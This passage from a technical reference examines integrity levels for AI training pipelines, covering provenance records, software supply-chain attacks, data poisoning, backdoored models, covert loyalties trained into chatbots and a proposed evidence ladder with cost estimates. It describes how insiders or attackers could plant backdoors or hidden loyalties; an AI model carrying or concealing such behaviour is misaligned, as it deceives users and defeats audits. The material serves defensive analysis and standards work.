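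- dforge-mcp, 9 September: someone used a maintainer's account for 105 minutes and rewrote the release workflow so that it would publish without approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the malicious version was the latest one for about 35 minutes.

A higher Build level wouldn't have stopped these four attacks, because the platform correctly built the code it received. Two-person review, as in Source Level 4, is the more relevant defence. But the Red Hat attacker got around review, so whoever accepts a package would also need to require signed evidence that the review took place. Many small projects have only one maintainer, so they have nobody else to review changes.

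A model developer faces the same problem with training code, since an attacker could use a stolen account to submit a malicious change to an uncompromised platform. Data poisoning is worse in one respect, because the attacker doesn't need an account.

### What the attestations revealed to investigators

The Ultralytics attestations still helped investigators. They showed that the first malicious versions had come through the project's normal workflow, so the attacker had altered either the source code or the build. This narrowed the search considerably, and investigators later found the poisoned cache.

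A second round of malicious versions had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository. This suggested a different route, and the attacker had in fact used an old publishing password that nobody had cancelled. Installers that refused versions without attestations would have blocked the second round but not the first.

In the dforge-mcp case, the attestation is still in Sigstore's public log and identifies the attacker's commit, so anyone can look up which version of the source produced the malware. The TanStack attestations all pointed to the correct repository and workflow, but the two workflow runs that published the packages had ended in failure. SLSA says that an alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

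Once investigators of compromised software know which commit introduced the malware, they can find it by reading the changed lines. Investigators of a poisoned model might use a training record to identify dataset f310… just as quickly, but they would then have to find 250 poisoned documents among 15 billion, perhaps without knowing the trigger.

### Truthful records of a harmful recipe

SLSA's levels don't cover dishonest producers, but they may matter more for AI because it is hard to see what a model has learned. Suppose a company's leaders want their chatbot to favour a politician they support. They commission thousands of conversations that teach this, register them as "dialogue set 14" and train on them using the normal process, so every statement in the signed record is true.

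Publishing the record wouldn't necessarily expose them, because readers can't tell what dialogue set 14 contains from its digest. Questioning the model may not expose them either. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that such audits mostly missed covert loyalties, while checks of the training data did better.

An auditor therefore needs to see the data, and a dishonest company will try to prevent that. It could hand over a harmless dataset instead, but that dataset's digest wouldn't match the signed record. An employee who leaked the real conversations could use the digest in the record to prove that the company had trained on them. So a truthful record makes the company's conduct harder to deny, provided somebody gets hold of the data.

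### Traits that pass through synthetic data

Inspecting training data may not reveal a compromise if another model wrote the data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an effect that Cloud and colleagues call subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on text the teacher wrote, even though the text has nothing to do with the trait. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique for detecting this in the data. They warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successors this way, although a loyalty may be harder to transmit than a simpler trait.

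According to Banerjee and Aarne, the effect occurs only if both models come from the same base model. This makes some steps in a pipeline riskier than others. In the earlier example, job 212 fine-tuned base-2 on customer-service conversations. If an older chatbot, also made from base-2, had written those conversations, a hidden trait could pass to the new chatbot. A model trained from scratch on the same text should be much safer from the hidden effect, but it could still learn from any openly biased or malicious content.

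Unlike a content filter, a provenance record can show which synthetic samples came from a close relative of the model in training, provided it identifies the model that wrote each sample. The developer can then use a different teacher or examine the relative more closely. The record doesn't prove that a teacher is clean, because a teacher with a perfect record may still have a backdoor.

### Using the records after a discovery

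Suppose researchers find next year that older model 83fb…, which wrote the synthetic text in the earlier chain, has a backdoor. With complete provenance records, this function finds everything made from it, directly or indirectly:

```python
def affected(records, bad):
    found = {bad}
    for r in records:            # in the order the steps ran
        if found & set(r["inputs"]):
            found.add(r["output"])
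    return found - {bad}
```

For 83fb…, it returns the synthetic text, the training set, both pretraining outputs and the released weights. If the problem were in the customer-service conversations, 90ab…, it would return only the released weights. The results show the company where to look and which customers to warn, but they don't prove that these files are compromised. Without records, the company would have to suspect every model it had made.

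The records also show how far back the company has to go. If the conversations were bad, it could return to base model 58cc… and repeat a job that took less than nine hours. If the synthetic text were bad, it would have to repeat the three-month run, because even the earliest stored checkpoint had trained on it. An earlier checkpoint helps most when the bad data entered late, such as when engineers added a new source halfway through. But if 250 poisoned documents are scattered evenly through the training text, there is about a 92% chance that the first one appears in the first 1% of the run.

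The company can also re-examine old models as detection improves. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first, and the defender can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards. This advantage lasts only as long as the company keeps the data, because nobody can search a digest for poisoned samples. The training text in the earlier example is 60 terabytes, which is small enough to keep for years.

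Better tools may also make the search easier. Banerjee and Aarne think finding the training samples behind a known bad behaviour is more manageable than filtering out every possible kind of poison in advance, though they still list it as an unsolved problem. If customers reported that a coding model wrote insecure code for government projects, investigators would at least know what kind of sample to look for.

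### How much of the objection survives

The objection is right that an integrity level can't certify a model's behaviour. Better record keeping won't fix this, because the missing evidence is about what the model learned from the data. A company that cited signed records to advertise a model as free of backdoors would mislead its customers. The objection is also right about dishonest developers, unless outsiders can examine the data.

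A model with a perfect record can still be compromised, but this is a weak argument against keeping records. Without integrity controls, an intruder could prepare a backdoored model, test it thoroughly and swap it in. With these controls, the intruder has to insert the backdoor through the declared data or approved code, which usually gives much less control over the result. The main exception is an insider who can add post-training data, so the developer has to check that data most carefully.

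Records help later investigations only if somebody notices that something is wrong. A backdoor that nobody has triggered gives investigators no reason to search the records, and it may do its damage the first time someone uses it. So even if every signature is valid, a developer also has to filter its data, test its models and limit what they can do after release.

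## How could integrity levels for AI be defined?

An integrity level could grade the evidence a developer produces, as SLSA does for software, or the strongest attacker the developer can withstand, as the research institute RAND does in its security levels for model weights. Either way, the level can't certify how a model behaves. Evidence is the better basis for a level because other people can check it, but a useful scale would also state which attacks each level stops. It would probably need separate grades for data, code, training and release, since a developer can do well on one and badly on another.

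### Grading the evidence

Integrity levels can be defined by requirements that a release must meet, such as a valid signature and a chain of records without gaps. A program can check these within seconds, and two people who check the same release will get the same answer. Developers can also see from the requirements what to do next, such as moving the signing key out of reach of the training jobs, without having to guess who might attack or how skilled the attackers are.

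A badly defended company can still produce good evidence. For example, it could sign every checkpoint but protect the signing service with a weak password. The malicious TanStack packages of May 2026 had genuine signatures. A developer under pressure to reach a level may also do the minimum that satisfies the wording, for instance by having a second engineer approve changes without reading them.

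SLSA partly addresses this by describing the attackers that each Build level should deter. Level 2 should deter unsophisticated attackers and people with something to lose, such as employees. At Level 3, forging a record should require exploiting a flaw that is "beyond the capabilities of most adversaries". These descriptions are rough and don't specify attackers' budgets or team sizes. A platform reaches a level by meeting its requirements and doesn't have to withstand a test attack.

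### Grading the attacker

A government agency that buys a model may mostly want to know whether a foreign intelligence service could have tampered with it. The agency can learn this from a grade based on which attackers the developer's defences could stop. This kind of grade also counts defences that leave no trace in a model's records, such as locked rooms and staff background checks. And it lets developers choose their own mix of defences, which matters because the technology changes every few months.

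RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report about theft, sets out five security levels. Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose three integrity levels based on RAND's top three.

| Integrity level | RAND level | Attackers | Team | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SL3 | Leading criminal hackers, well-funded terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | About 10 experienced professionals | Up to $1 million |
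| 2 | SL4 | Standard operations by state-backed groups and many foreign intelligence agencies | About 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 3 | SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for several years | Close to $1 billion |

The attack budget rises tenfold from Level 1 to Level 2 but a hundredfold from Level 2 to Level 3, so a developer that could withstand a $50 million attack would get the same grade as one that could barely withstand a $10 million attack. The scale also doesn't fit insiders well, because an engineer who already has access to the post-training data or an executive who can override the controls needs no budget.

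Banerjee and Aarne want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to turn the levels into a voluntary standard. The standard would start with Level 1 and add Level 3 only when the necessary technology is ready. It would cover both integrity and secrecy, so that developers don't have to follow several competing standards.

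They list what the standard should cover, including data provenance, approval by more than one person, monitoring for insider threats, and checks on the weights a company serves to users. They also want users to be able to confirm which system prompt a model is running and which written specification the developer trained it to follow. But they don't assign these protections to particular levels, so a developer aiming for Level 2 would know which attackers to prepare for but not which defences would be enough. The draft SL5 Standard does set detailed requirements, but only for the top of RAND's scale.

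### Why resistance is hard to test

Hiring people to attack a developer, which security engineers call red teaming, can show convincingly that its security is poor. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 1997 US military exercise in which a National Security Agency team, using only publicly available tools and equipment, exposed weak defences across the government. If an attack fails, though, another team might still succeed. Showing that security is good enough for Level 3 would mean hiring 1,000 experts for several years, which nobody will do for a test.

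Banerjee and Aarne suggest that teams from the intelligence agencies try to break into the developer's systems, while specialist companies try to corrupt a model from an assumed level of access. The specialists would start with full access and complete knowledge of the defences, then lose some of that access or knowledge in each later round. This would show how much access and knowledge the developer must deny attackers to block them reliably.

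The specialists would attack a copy of the training system, because a successful attack on a real run could waste millions of dollars of computation. Banerjee and Aarne aren't confident that a copy would be realistic enough. They also don't know how to test poisoning during pretraining. Later training might remove the planted behaviour, and if it didn't, the company would have to start the run again.

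Attackers also improve, so a grade based on their abilities goes out of date. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI tools to give moderately skilled groups abilities that once required a state's resources, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 makes this easier to believe. Withstanding ten people with $1 million might be much harder in 2028 than in 2026, so the grade would need a date and regular retesting.

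An attacker's budget is an especially poor guide to the risk of data poisoning. Someone could once have bought control of 0.01% of a large image dataset for $60 a year. A company could build a data centre that withstands a billion-dollar attack and still train on text that an amateur poisoned before a crawler collected it.

Levels based on attackers are therefore more useful for planning than for labelling. They help a developer decide which threats its defences have to stop, but a customer can't check whether the defences stop them. A label based on evidence is less ambitious, but somebody can verify its claims.

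### Published steps based on evidence

The Coalition for Secure AI's paper on signing, which its board approved in September 2025, has three maturity levels.

| Maturity level | What the developer signs | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Basic artifact integrity | The model's files, treated as a sealed package | That the files are unchanged and who signed them |
| 2: Signature chaining and lineage | The model and its links to earlier models and other dependencies | Which signed models it came from |
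| 3: Structured attestations and policy | Detailed claims about the development process, the model's properties and its compliance with rules | Whether those claims satisfy the user's own policy, automatically |

CoSAI grades how much the signed statements cover. Its levels are in a sensible order for adoption, because a company can start signing files long before it can describe a whole training run. But the level descriptions don't specify who or what has to write the statements. An engineer could type a detailed but false history of a model, sign it with a personal key and appear to meet Level 3. SLSA's Build levels focus on this problem, so the two schemes work better together.

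SLSA version 1.2 groups its levels into tracks for source code and builds, but has no track for datasets or trained weights. Its maintainers say it can apply to any kind of artefact, and Google's proof of concept treated a training job as a build.

SLSA's terms fit AI models awkwardly. It defines a source as something that people wrote or reviewed directly, and a dependency as any other artefact that goes into a build. Nobody has reviewed 15 trillion tokens, so most training data counts as a dependency. A product's Build level doesn't depend on its dependencies, so a model trained entirely on unchecked text could reach Build Level 3. This is a bigger gap for a model than for ordinary software, where it leaves out some libraries, because training data is the source of most of a model's behaviour.

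### An illustrative ladder

The following ladder is this reference's own illustration, and no standards body has adopted it. It grades evidence and lists an attack that each tier stops. Each tier includes the requirements of the tiers below it. An attack counts as "stopped" only if somebody checks the evidence and rejects a model that fails.

| Tier | Requirement | Evidence shown | Attack stopped | Attack left open |
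|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None | Everything below |
| 1 | The developer signs the whole release and a provenance record | A signature from the expected signer, and digests of the data, code and any base model | Someone swaps files on a model hub | An insider swaps the weights before signing, or writes a false record |
| 2 | The training platform writes and signs a record of every job | An unbroken chain of records from the stored data to the release | A researcher replaces a stored checkpoint between two jobs | A job steals the signing key, interferes with another job or downloads undeclared data |
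| 3 | Jobs can't reach the key or each other, and run sealed where possible | The same chain with network settings included, and an assessor's report on the platform | A hijacked job forges its record or brings in undeclared data | A platform administrator alters both the run and its record |
| 4 | Someone independent repeats the training, or hardware attests to every machine | Matching digests, or signed reports from the chips | An administrator secretly alters the run | Poison in the declared data, malicious code that reviewers approved, and gaps in the chosen method |

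At Tier 1, the researcher in the earlier case can replace checkpoint 9d71… with her own poisoned copy, d406…, and the company will sign the resulting model without noticing. At Tier 2, the platform hashes the checkpoint when one job saves it and again when the next job loads it, so anyone who checks the chain will find the mismatch. She could still try to steal the signing key from inside a job and write a false record. Tier 3 prevents that, so she needs an administrator's help. At Tier 4, the administrator also has to get past an auditor's checks or the chips' protections.

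Tier 2 records have to be generated automatically because there would be too many for people to write. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, reports that hardware failures in the largest AI data centres happen daily and sometimes hourly. If every failure forced a restart, a three-month run would have between about 90 and 2,200 segments, each with its own record.

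"Sealed where possible" in Tier 3 is deliberately vague to allow reinforcement learning with logged inputs and sealed weight updates. If the company trains one model across several data centres, the seal has to cover every site. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept or alter the traffic between sites, so the machines at each end have to encrypt it and confirm each other's identity.

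Tier 4 allows either a partial re-run, which can miss a brief change, or hardware attestation, which can fail against physical attacks. Its label should also state the method and the share of the run that it covered, for example "Tier 4, 5% repeated", so that readers know which weakness applies.

Tier 4 also needs a rule for mismatches, since faulty chips can cause them too, and Guo and Tomlinson report that many defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests. A reasonable rule would be to withhold the grade until someone explains the mismatch.

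### The ladder applied to three releases

The developer of a closed frontier model, which customers use only through an API, has good reasons to reach Tier 3, because it employs hundreds of people who might make mistakes or have their accounts stolen. It can keep complete records without publishing them. But customers see only the model's answers and have no files to hash or chain to check, so they can't tell whether the model is at Tier 3 or Tier 0.

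The ladder has to separate the tier a developer has reached from the tier it has shown it reached. An outside auditor could narrow this gap by examining the records and signing a summary. The release requirement in Tier 1 also has to change because there is no download to sign. The developer could instead sign a digest of the weights it serves and let the auditor check it against the weights on its servers.

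Releasing a model's weights but not its training data makes the end of the pipeline easier to check, but not the start. Anyone can download the files and verify a signature, so Tier 1 takes little effort. The provenance record can contain digests of the secret datasets, but a user can infer almost nothing from them about what the model learned. DeepSeek says the training of its V4-Pro model is repeatable bit for bit, which is the hardest technical part of Tier 4, but nobody outside the company can use this to check the model without the data.

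OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an example of the third kind of release. Its developers publish the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints as well as the weights. An outsider could read the code, search the data for a suspicious phrase or, with enough chips, repeat part of the training.

This kind of release exposes a flaw in the ladder. A fully open model would be at Tier 0 if its developers signed nothing, while a closed model with an auditor's summary might be at Tier 3. Yet outsiders could find out far more about the open model. Someone could still replace an unsigned file, so openness doesn't ensure integrity, but the ranking seems wrong for anyone who wants to investigate a model independently.

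The rule that each tier includes the ones below causes a similar problem. SLSA lets matching builds from independent platforms satisfy all its Build requirements. By the same reasoning, if an independent party re-ran an open model's full training and got matching digests, that would be better evidence than Tier 3's report on the original cluster. The ladder should let a full re-run replace the platform requirements, but a re-run of a small sample is too weak to replace them.

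### One number or four grades

The three releases differ mainly in which parts of the pipeline outsiders can check.

| Release | Data | Code | Training | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier model | Auditor only | Auditor only | Auditor only | Auditor only, on the company's servers |
| Open weights, secret data | Auditor only | Auditor only, unless published | Auditor only | Anyone, if signed |
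| Fully open model | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone with enough chips | Anyone, if signed |

A single number can't summarize the four columns. Averaging them would be misleading, because signing the files well doesn't stop an attacker from poisoning the data. Using the lowest grade is safer but discourages improvement. A company that spent a year hardening its cluster would see no change in its grade if it still bought post-training data from a supplier that kept no records.

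SLSA reserves separate tracks for unrelated threats, and AI pipelines fairly clearly face such threats. Poisoning web data, changing code, altering a training run and swapping a released file each require different access, and defending against one does little to prevent the others.

Four grades therefore seem better than one, and two of them could mostly reuse existing work. Training code is ordinary code, so SLSA's Source levels would fit it, and CoSAI's steps would be a starting point for the release grade. Tiers 2 to 4 of the ladder would mostly become the training grade.

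The data grade is the hardest to define because no check can show that a dataset is clean, so it could cover only how carefully the developer handles data. A low grade might require only a list of sources. A higher one might require the developer to pin every dataset to a digest when it arrives, record which model wrote each synthetic sample, and test its filters with planted examples. The highest might require the developer to let an outside expert search the data. Even then, 250 poisoned documents could get through, so the grade needs a name like "data handling", which doesn't imply that the data is safe.

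Four grades make the label harder to read, and SLSA's maintainers warn that every extra track adds complexity. If a procurement officer insists on one number for a contract, the lowest of the four would be the least misleading, as long as the label also shows the other three.

### What a fine-tuned model inherits

Suppose base-2, the base model in the earlier example, has a training grade of Tier 3, and the company fine-tunes it in job 212 on a platform that reaches only Tier 2. The new model can't keep the base model's grade, because somebody could have tampered with job 212. It should get Tier 2 for its own training, with the base model's Tier 3 listed beside it.

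The reverse case is more dangerous. A careful company downloads a model with no records, fine-tunes it on an excellent platform and advertises the result as Tier 3. That label would be accurate under SLSA, where a product's level doesn't depend on the levels of its dependencies. But most of what the new model can do comes from the base model, including any backdoor the base model already had. The label "Tier 3, from a base model at Tier 0" would be much fairer.

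A stricter rule would give every model the lowest grade found anywhere in its history. SLSA rejected this rule for software as unworkable, and the same problem arises for AI. In the earlier chain, older model 83fb… generated some of the training text. If its makers kept no records, the strict rule would hold the new model at Tier 0 forever, even if the company did everything right afterwards. It seems workable to show the grades of a model's direct parents and let the data grade cover the origin of synthetic text.

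A merged model has several parent models, so its label should show the lowest of their grades. A quantised copy needs no grade of its own if a user can recreate it exactly from the signed original. Otherwise, the quantisation step should have a grade, like any other job.

CoSAI expects companies at different maturity levels to exchange models for a long time. It recommends that a user who finds missing records upstream fall back on whatever checks are still possible. That is practical, but the derived model's record has to show the gap. Otherwise, a model of unknown origin could appear to have a trustworthy history after a few fine-tuning steps.

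### What official texts ask for

Governments mostly publish lists of good practices and leave developers to decide how far to go. The closest to a supply-chain standard is *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), Australian government guidance that came out in its current form in March 2026. Agencies from Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States collaborated on it. The guidance is for any organisation that develops or uses AI. The agencies recommend:

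- a bill of materials for each AI system
- hashes and digital signatures for data, models and software
- a registry of model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved
- isolated storage for outside data until someone has tested it
- contracts that give customers the right to audit a supplier

The guidance doesn't define levels. Each organisation decides which measures to prioritise based on its own risk assessment. This makes sense because the guidance has to suit both a hospital buying a chatbot and a company training one. But two suppliers could both claim to follow it even if one only checks hashes and the other audits its whole supply chain.

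The agencies also use "reproducible build" in an unusual way, to mean that a developer releases a model's components and build instructions, and the user assembles the model and verifies it with a checksum. This would work for packaging or quantising if the instructions were complete. For training, the checksum will match only if the run is deterministic, and the user needs the resources to repeat it. If the agencies turn the list into levels, this item should be near the top, far above ordinary signatures.

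The agencies also suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use, because this can disrupt malware hidden in the weights. Any of these steps invalidates the developer's signature, so an organisation that follows the advice should check the original signature first, then make the change in a recorded job and sign the new version.

NIST's draft on AI data centres covers the machines and software that train and run models. NIST published it on 27 July 2026 and accepted comments until 25 September. Guo and Tomlinson list poisoned datasets, dishonest employees and tampered firmware among the threats, and they also count autonomous AI agents as insiders. They write that operators need records that follow data "from initial ingestion to its ultimate influence on a model's weights".

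A platform can record that a document went into a training run, but nobody can yet reliably trace how that document affected a frontier model's weights. The second half of this requirement is therefore closer to a research goal than a rule an assessor could apply today.

The draft doesn't appear to set levels, but Guo and Tomlinson say that operators should categorise the security requirements for raw data, intermediate data and models, which could lead to separate grades for each. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that the draft also discusses confidential computing and recommends human approval before a model goes into production. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but the firm points out that earlier NIST documents ended up in federal contracts. A final version could therefore become binding for companies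 that sell to the government.

NIST SP 800-218A, published in 2024, adapts the institute's advice on secure software development to generative AI. It recommends checking training data for poisoning and tampering before use. It gives each task a high, medium or low priority, which helps a developer decide what to do first but doesn't grade the developer.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to RAND's approach. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers their protections should stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. Each company sets its own goal, so there is no shared scale. The chapter focuses mainly on theft and unauthorised access rather than altered training.

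### Who could assess a claimed level

Much of the checking at the lower tiers needs no professional assessor. A user's software can verify the signature for Tier 1, and anyone with the chain of records can look for gaps at Tier 2. But somebody still has to confirm that the signing key belongs to a training platform and not to an engineer's laptop.

Tier 3 depends on people who can examine a platform. Under SLSA's approach, a security engineer examines the platform and decides the highest level for which others should trust its signing key. For AI, this would suit cloud companies particularly well, since one examination could cover thousands of customers' fine-tuning jobs. A frontier developer with its own cluster would need a separate examination.

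SLSA suggests that customers could require certification by a trusted outside auditor. Auditors already assess companies against general security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, both of which FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines in its analysis of data centres that train frontier models. These auditors know how to check access rights and staff procedures, but they would need help from machine-learning engineers to judge whether a checkpoint conversion was harmless or a restart had a believable explanation.

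For Tier 4, an auditor needs the developer's data, the developer's code and suitable chips. Other AI developers have the skills and hardware, but no company would give a competitor its training data. A government laboratory might be a better choice for frontier models. For a fully open model, a university group could repeat a few segments and publish the result without needing permission.

Red teams could test whether the platform is as secure as its records indicate. Banerjee and Aarne propose starting with one or two volunteer companies, adding two or three more in the second year, and possibly making the tests compulsory from the third year for developers with large federal contracts. They want the results classified so that attackers can't learn from them. This is reasonable, but customers would then see only a pass or fail, or perhaps nothing.

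The developer will probably pay for the assessment, whoever does it, and may prefer an assessor who asks few questions. An assessor could reduce this problem by publishing its method, the dates of its visit and the parts of the pipeline it examined. Customers could also use the audit rights that the March 2026 guidance recommends, although a small customer is unlikely to get them from a frontier developer.

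A level should also expire, because engineers keep changing a platform after its assessment. If someone later finds that an intruder took control of the platform in March, customers should stop trusting anything it has signed since then. A transparency log shows which records existed before March, so the models those records describe can keep their levels.

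## What would each level cost a developer?

Reaching Tier 4 of the illustrative ladder might add about $44,000 a year to a small team's costs and about $65 million to a frontier laboratory's $300 million training run. Both totals rest mostly on assumptions, because nobody appears to have published a price for applying integrity levels to a training run. The contrast between the two developers is more reliable than either total. Even Tier 1 would cost the small team more than it spends on renting GPUs, while the laboratory would spend less than 0.2% of its training budget to reach that tier.

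### Prices and assumptions

The small team fine-tunes an open model with 8 billion parameters once a month. Each job is about the size of job 212 and takes nine hours on a machine with eight GPUs. The laboratory trains a model with a trillion parameters over 90 days, in 500,000 steps. Its budget is larger than the training costs of two older models, a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra (RAND, 2024).

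In the tables, M marks a measured figure, S a figure from a published source, and A an assumption. Figures without a letter are derived from the others.

| Input | Small team | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training bill | 12 jobs a year at $3 per GPU-hour (A), or $2,600 | $300 million (A) |
| Labour | $122 an hour (S) | $500,000 per person a year (A) |
| Storage | $20 per terabyte a month (A) | The same (A) |
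| Slowdown from repeatable training | 20% (A) | 5% (A) |

The hourly rate comes from EPRI's *SSDF Playbook Process Cost Estimate*, a 2025 budget guide from a research institute for the electricity industry. The guide covers general rules for secure software, so it is only a rough match for this work. EPRI budgets 12 to 24 hours for setting up and running an automated build pipeline, and a total of 40 to 120 hours of quality-assurance work per release. At its rate, a 2,000-hour working year costs $244,000. Frontier laboratories probably pay their engineers much more, which is why the assumption here is higher.

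### A small team with an 8-billion-parameter model

Each row shows what the team would add to the tier below in its first year.

| Tier | Engineering time | Extra compute | Storage | Delay | Secrecy lost | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 hours of set-up (S), 12 of signing (A) | None | None | 2 to 3 minutes per release (M) | Digests of the data and settings | $3,700 |
| 2 | 40 hours (A) | None (A) | 1.3 TB, $320 | None after the move (A) | Times and machine types of jobs | $5,200 |
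| 3 | 80 hours (A) | None (A) | None | Two weeks at the start (A) | Network settings | $9,800 |
| 4 | 176 hours (A) | $3,600 | None | 13 hours per release | An auditor reads the training data | $25,100 |

The 18 hours are the midpoint of EPRI's range for a pipeline. The signing delay scales up Sigstore's measurement on its slower machine.

Tier 2 is this cheap only if a cloud company offers a training service that writes and signs the records itself. Otherwise, the team would have to build a control layer for a single machine, and the same two or three people would probably administer it and submit the jobs. Those people could change a record as easily as a checkpoint, so the team would have spent the money without getting the protection.

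At Tier 3, the team has to pin every package to a specific version and remove anything that downloads files during training. The cloud company would pay for the assessor's report on its platform, but a team with its own server would have to pay for the whole assessment.

At Tier 4, an auditor can repeat an entire job for about $260 in computing, so the small team could have stronger evidence about its own training than the laboratory has. The team would need about 80 hours to make its training repeatable, and the auditor would need another eight for each release. The team might not be able to hire an auditor, because privacy law or its contracts may forbid it from sharing customers' conversations.

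Labour makes up 91% of the $44,000, so the estimate of hours matters far more than the price of GPUs or storage. If every task took twice as long, the total would rise to about $83,000. Doubling the GPU price would raise it to only $47,000, and doubling the storage price would add about $300.

### Storing the laboratory's checkpoints

At about 14 bytes per parameter, the laboratory's checkpoints would take up:

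```
one checkpoint        1 trillion × 14 bytes  = 14 terabytes
every step            500,000 × 14 TB        = 7 exabytes
every thousandth      500 × 14 TB            = 7 petabytes
```

At the assumed rate, storing 7 petabytes would cost $140,000 a month, or about $1.7 million a year. Keeping every step would cost about $1.7 billion a year, more than five times the price of the run. The cluster would also have to write 14 terabytes every 16 seconds for three months.

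A thousand steps take a little over four hours. The laboratory probably saves checkpoints at least that often already, in case of a crash, so it would mostly be paying to keep files it would otherwise delete. Archive storage at an assumed $1 per terabyte a month would cut the annual bill to $84,000, though an auditor might have to wait for each file.

Keeping fewer checkpoints saves money but limits the audit. Re-running 1% of the steps, or 5,000 steps, covers only five complete stretches between saved checkpoints. With ten times as many checkpoints, the auditor could repeat 50 shorter stretches across the run, but this would add $15 million a year in ordinary storage or about $760,000 in the archive.

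### Re-running 1%, 10% or all of the run

The laboratory would have to make the whole run repeatable, even if the auditor later repeated only a small part of it. With C as the ordinary cost of the run, s as the slowdown and r as the share that the auditor repeats, the extra cost is:

```
C × (s + r × (1 + s))
```

DeepSeek hasn't published a figure for its own slowdown, so this table shows three possibilities for the $300 million run.

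| Share re-run | 1% slowdown | 5% slowdown | 15% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $6 million | $18 million | $48 million |
| 10% | $33 million | $47 million | $80 million |
| All | $306 million | $330 million | $390 million |

In the middle column, a 1% audit costs about $3 million to carry out, but the slowdown from making training repeatable costs $15 million. Speeding up repeatable training could therefore save more on small audits than shrinking the sample. A laboratory that already wants repeatable runs for debugging, as DeepSeek did, could reasonably leave the $15 million out of its security budget.

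Hardware attestation would avoid the re-run. Asad and Grunseid measured a 13% slowdown on one machine. At that rate, attestation would cost about $39 million here, but the cost for a full cluster could be much higher.

### The laboratory's whole budget

| Tier | Engineering time | Extra compute | Storage | Delay | Secrecy lost | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 person-year (A) | Negligible | None | 4 to 28 minutes (M) | Digests of the data and code | $0.5 million |
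| 2 | 10 person-years (A) | Negligible (A) | 7 PB, $1.7 million | None if hashing runs in the background (A) | Dates of restarts and changed settings | $6.7 million |
| 3 | 30 person-years, and 25 lost to slower work (A) | 2% of the run (A), $6 million | None | 2 days | An assessor sees how the cluster works | $34.5 million |
| 4 | 10 person-years (A) | $18 million | None | 5 days | An auditor sees the data and code | $23 million |

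The Tier 1 delay is scaled up from Sigstore's measurements on its faster machine. The Tier 3 row includes an assumed $1 million for the assessor. Its 25 lost person-years assume that 500 researchers each lose 5% of their time, for instance because they can't log in to a machine to find a fault. The extra 2% of computing covers restarts on fresh machines. Tier 4 assumes a 1% audit.

An auditor's summary would limit the loss of secrecy in the first three tiers. Secrecy is harder to protect in Tier 4 because whoever repeats the training needs the data mixture and the code, which may be worth more to a competitor than the $65 million.

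| What changes | Low and high values | Total for all four tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Share re-run | 1% or 100% | $65 million or $377 million |
| Slowdown from repeatable training | 1% or 15% | $53 million or $95 million |
| Specialists' time | Half or double | $52 million or $90 million |
| Researchers' lost time | 1% or 15% | $55 million or $90 million |
| Storage, per terabyte a month | $1 or $40 | $63 million or $67 million |

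The total depends most on the share that the auditor repeats, which the laboratory and its customers can choose. Of the factors that nobody can choose, the slowdown has the largest effect. The laboratory could measure the slowdown in a short trial before committing to Tier 4.

The budget doesn't include false alarms. A laboratory that stops its cluster for a day to investigate a mismatched digest loses about $3.3 million of computing time. FAI notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack and recovering from it. To avoid that loss, a manager might let the run continue and investigate later, when any altered weights could already have influenced weeks of training.

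### What adopters have found difficult

Studies of ordinary software show what developers spend time on, but they don't give enough figures to replace the assumed hours. Tamanna, Fahl and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework*, collected 1,523 discussions of SLSA from 233 GitHub repositories. They used software to sort the discussions by topic and read 179 closely.

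| Main difficulty | Discussions | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Complex implementation | 901 | The tools that write provenance fail without an error message or don't fit the project |
| Unclear communication | 357 | The documentation doesn't explain terms such as "hermetic" |
| Limited feasibility | 219 | Checking attestations is confusing, and small projects have no second reviewer |
| Unclear relevance | 46 | Developers can't tell which attacks SLSA stops |

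These counts roughly show what people talk about, but they don't measure hours of work. The sample also consists mainly of SLSA's own repositories and projects that already used its tools, so it leaves out developers who looked at the requirements and gave up. Developers complained that the main tool for writing provenance didn't support anything other than ordinary software builds, which matters especially for AI because a training job is a very unusual build.

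Hermetic builds seem to be a common obstacle. Tamanna and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the Open Source Security Foundation and others in which more than half of the participants found some SLSA practices, including hermetic builds, difficult. This suggests that the 80-hour estimate for the small team's Tier 3 could easily be too low.

The evidence on reproducible builds is more discouraging. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 programs that run in trusted execution environments. Users of such a program need a reproducible build to check that the digest in the processor's report corresponds to the published source code.

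The developers of 88 of the 115 programs hadn't published both the source code and a digest or finished program to compare a rebuild with. The researchers tried to rebuild the other 27 and matched the digest for seven using public instructions. They reproduced three more after the developers supplied extra information. In total, 105 of the 115 programs (91%) were not reproducible.

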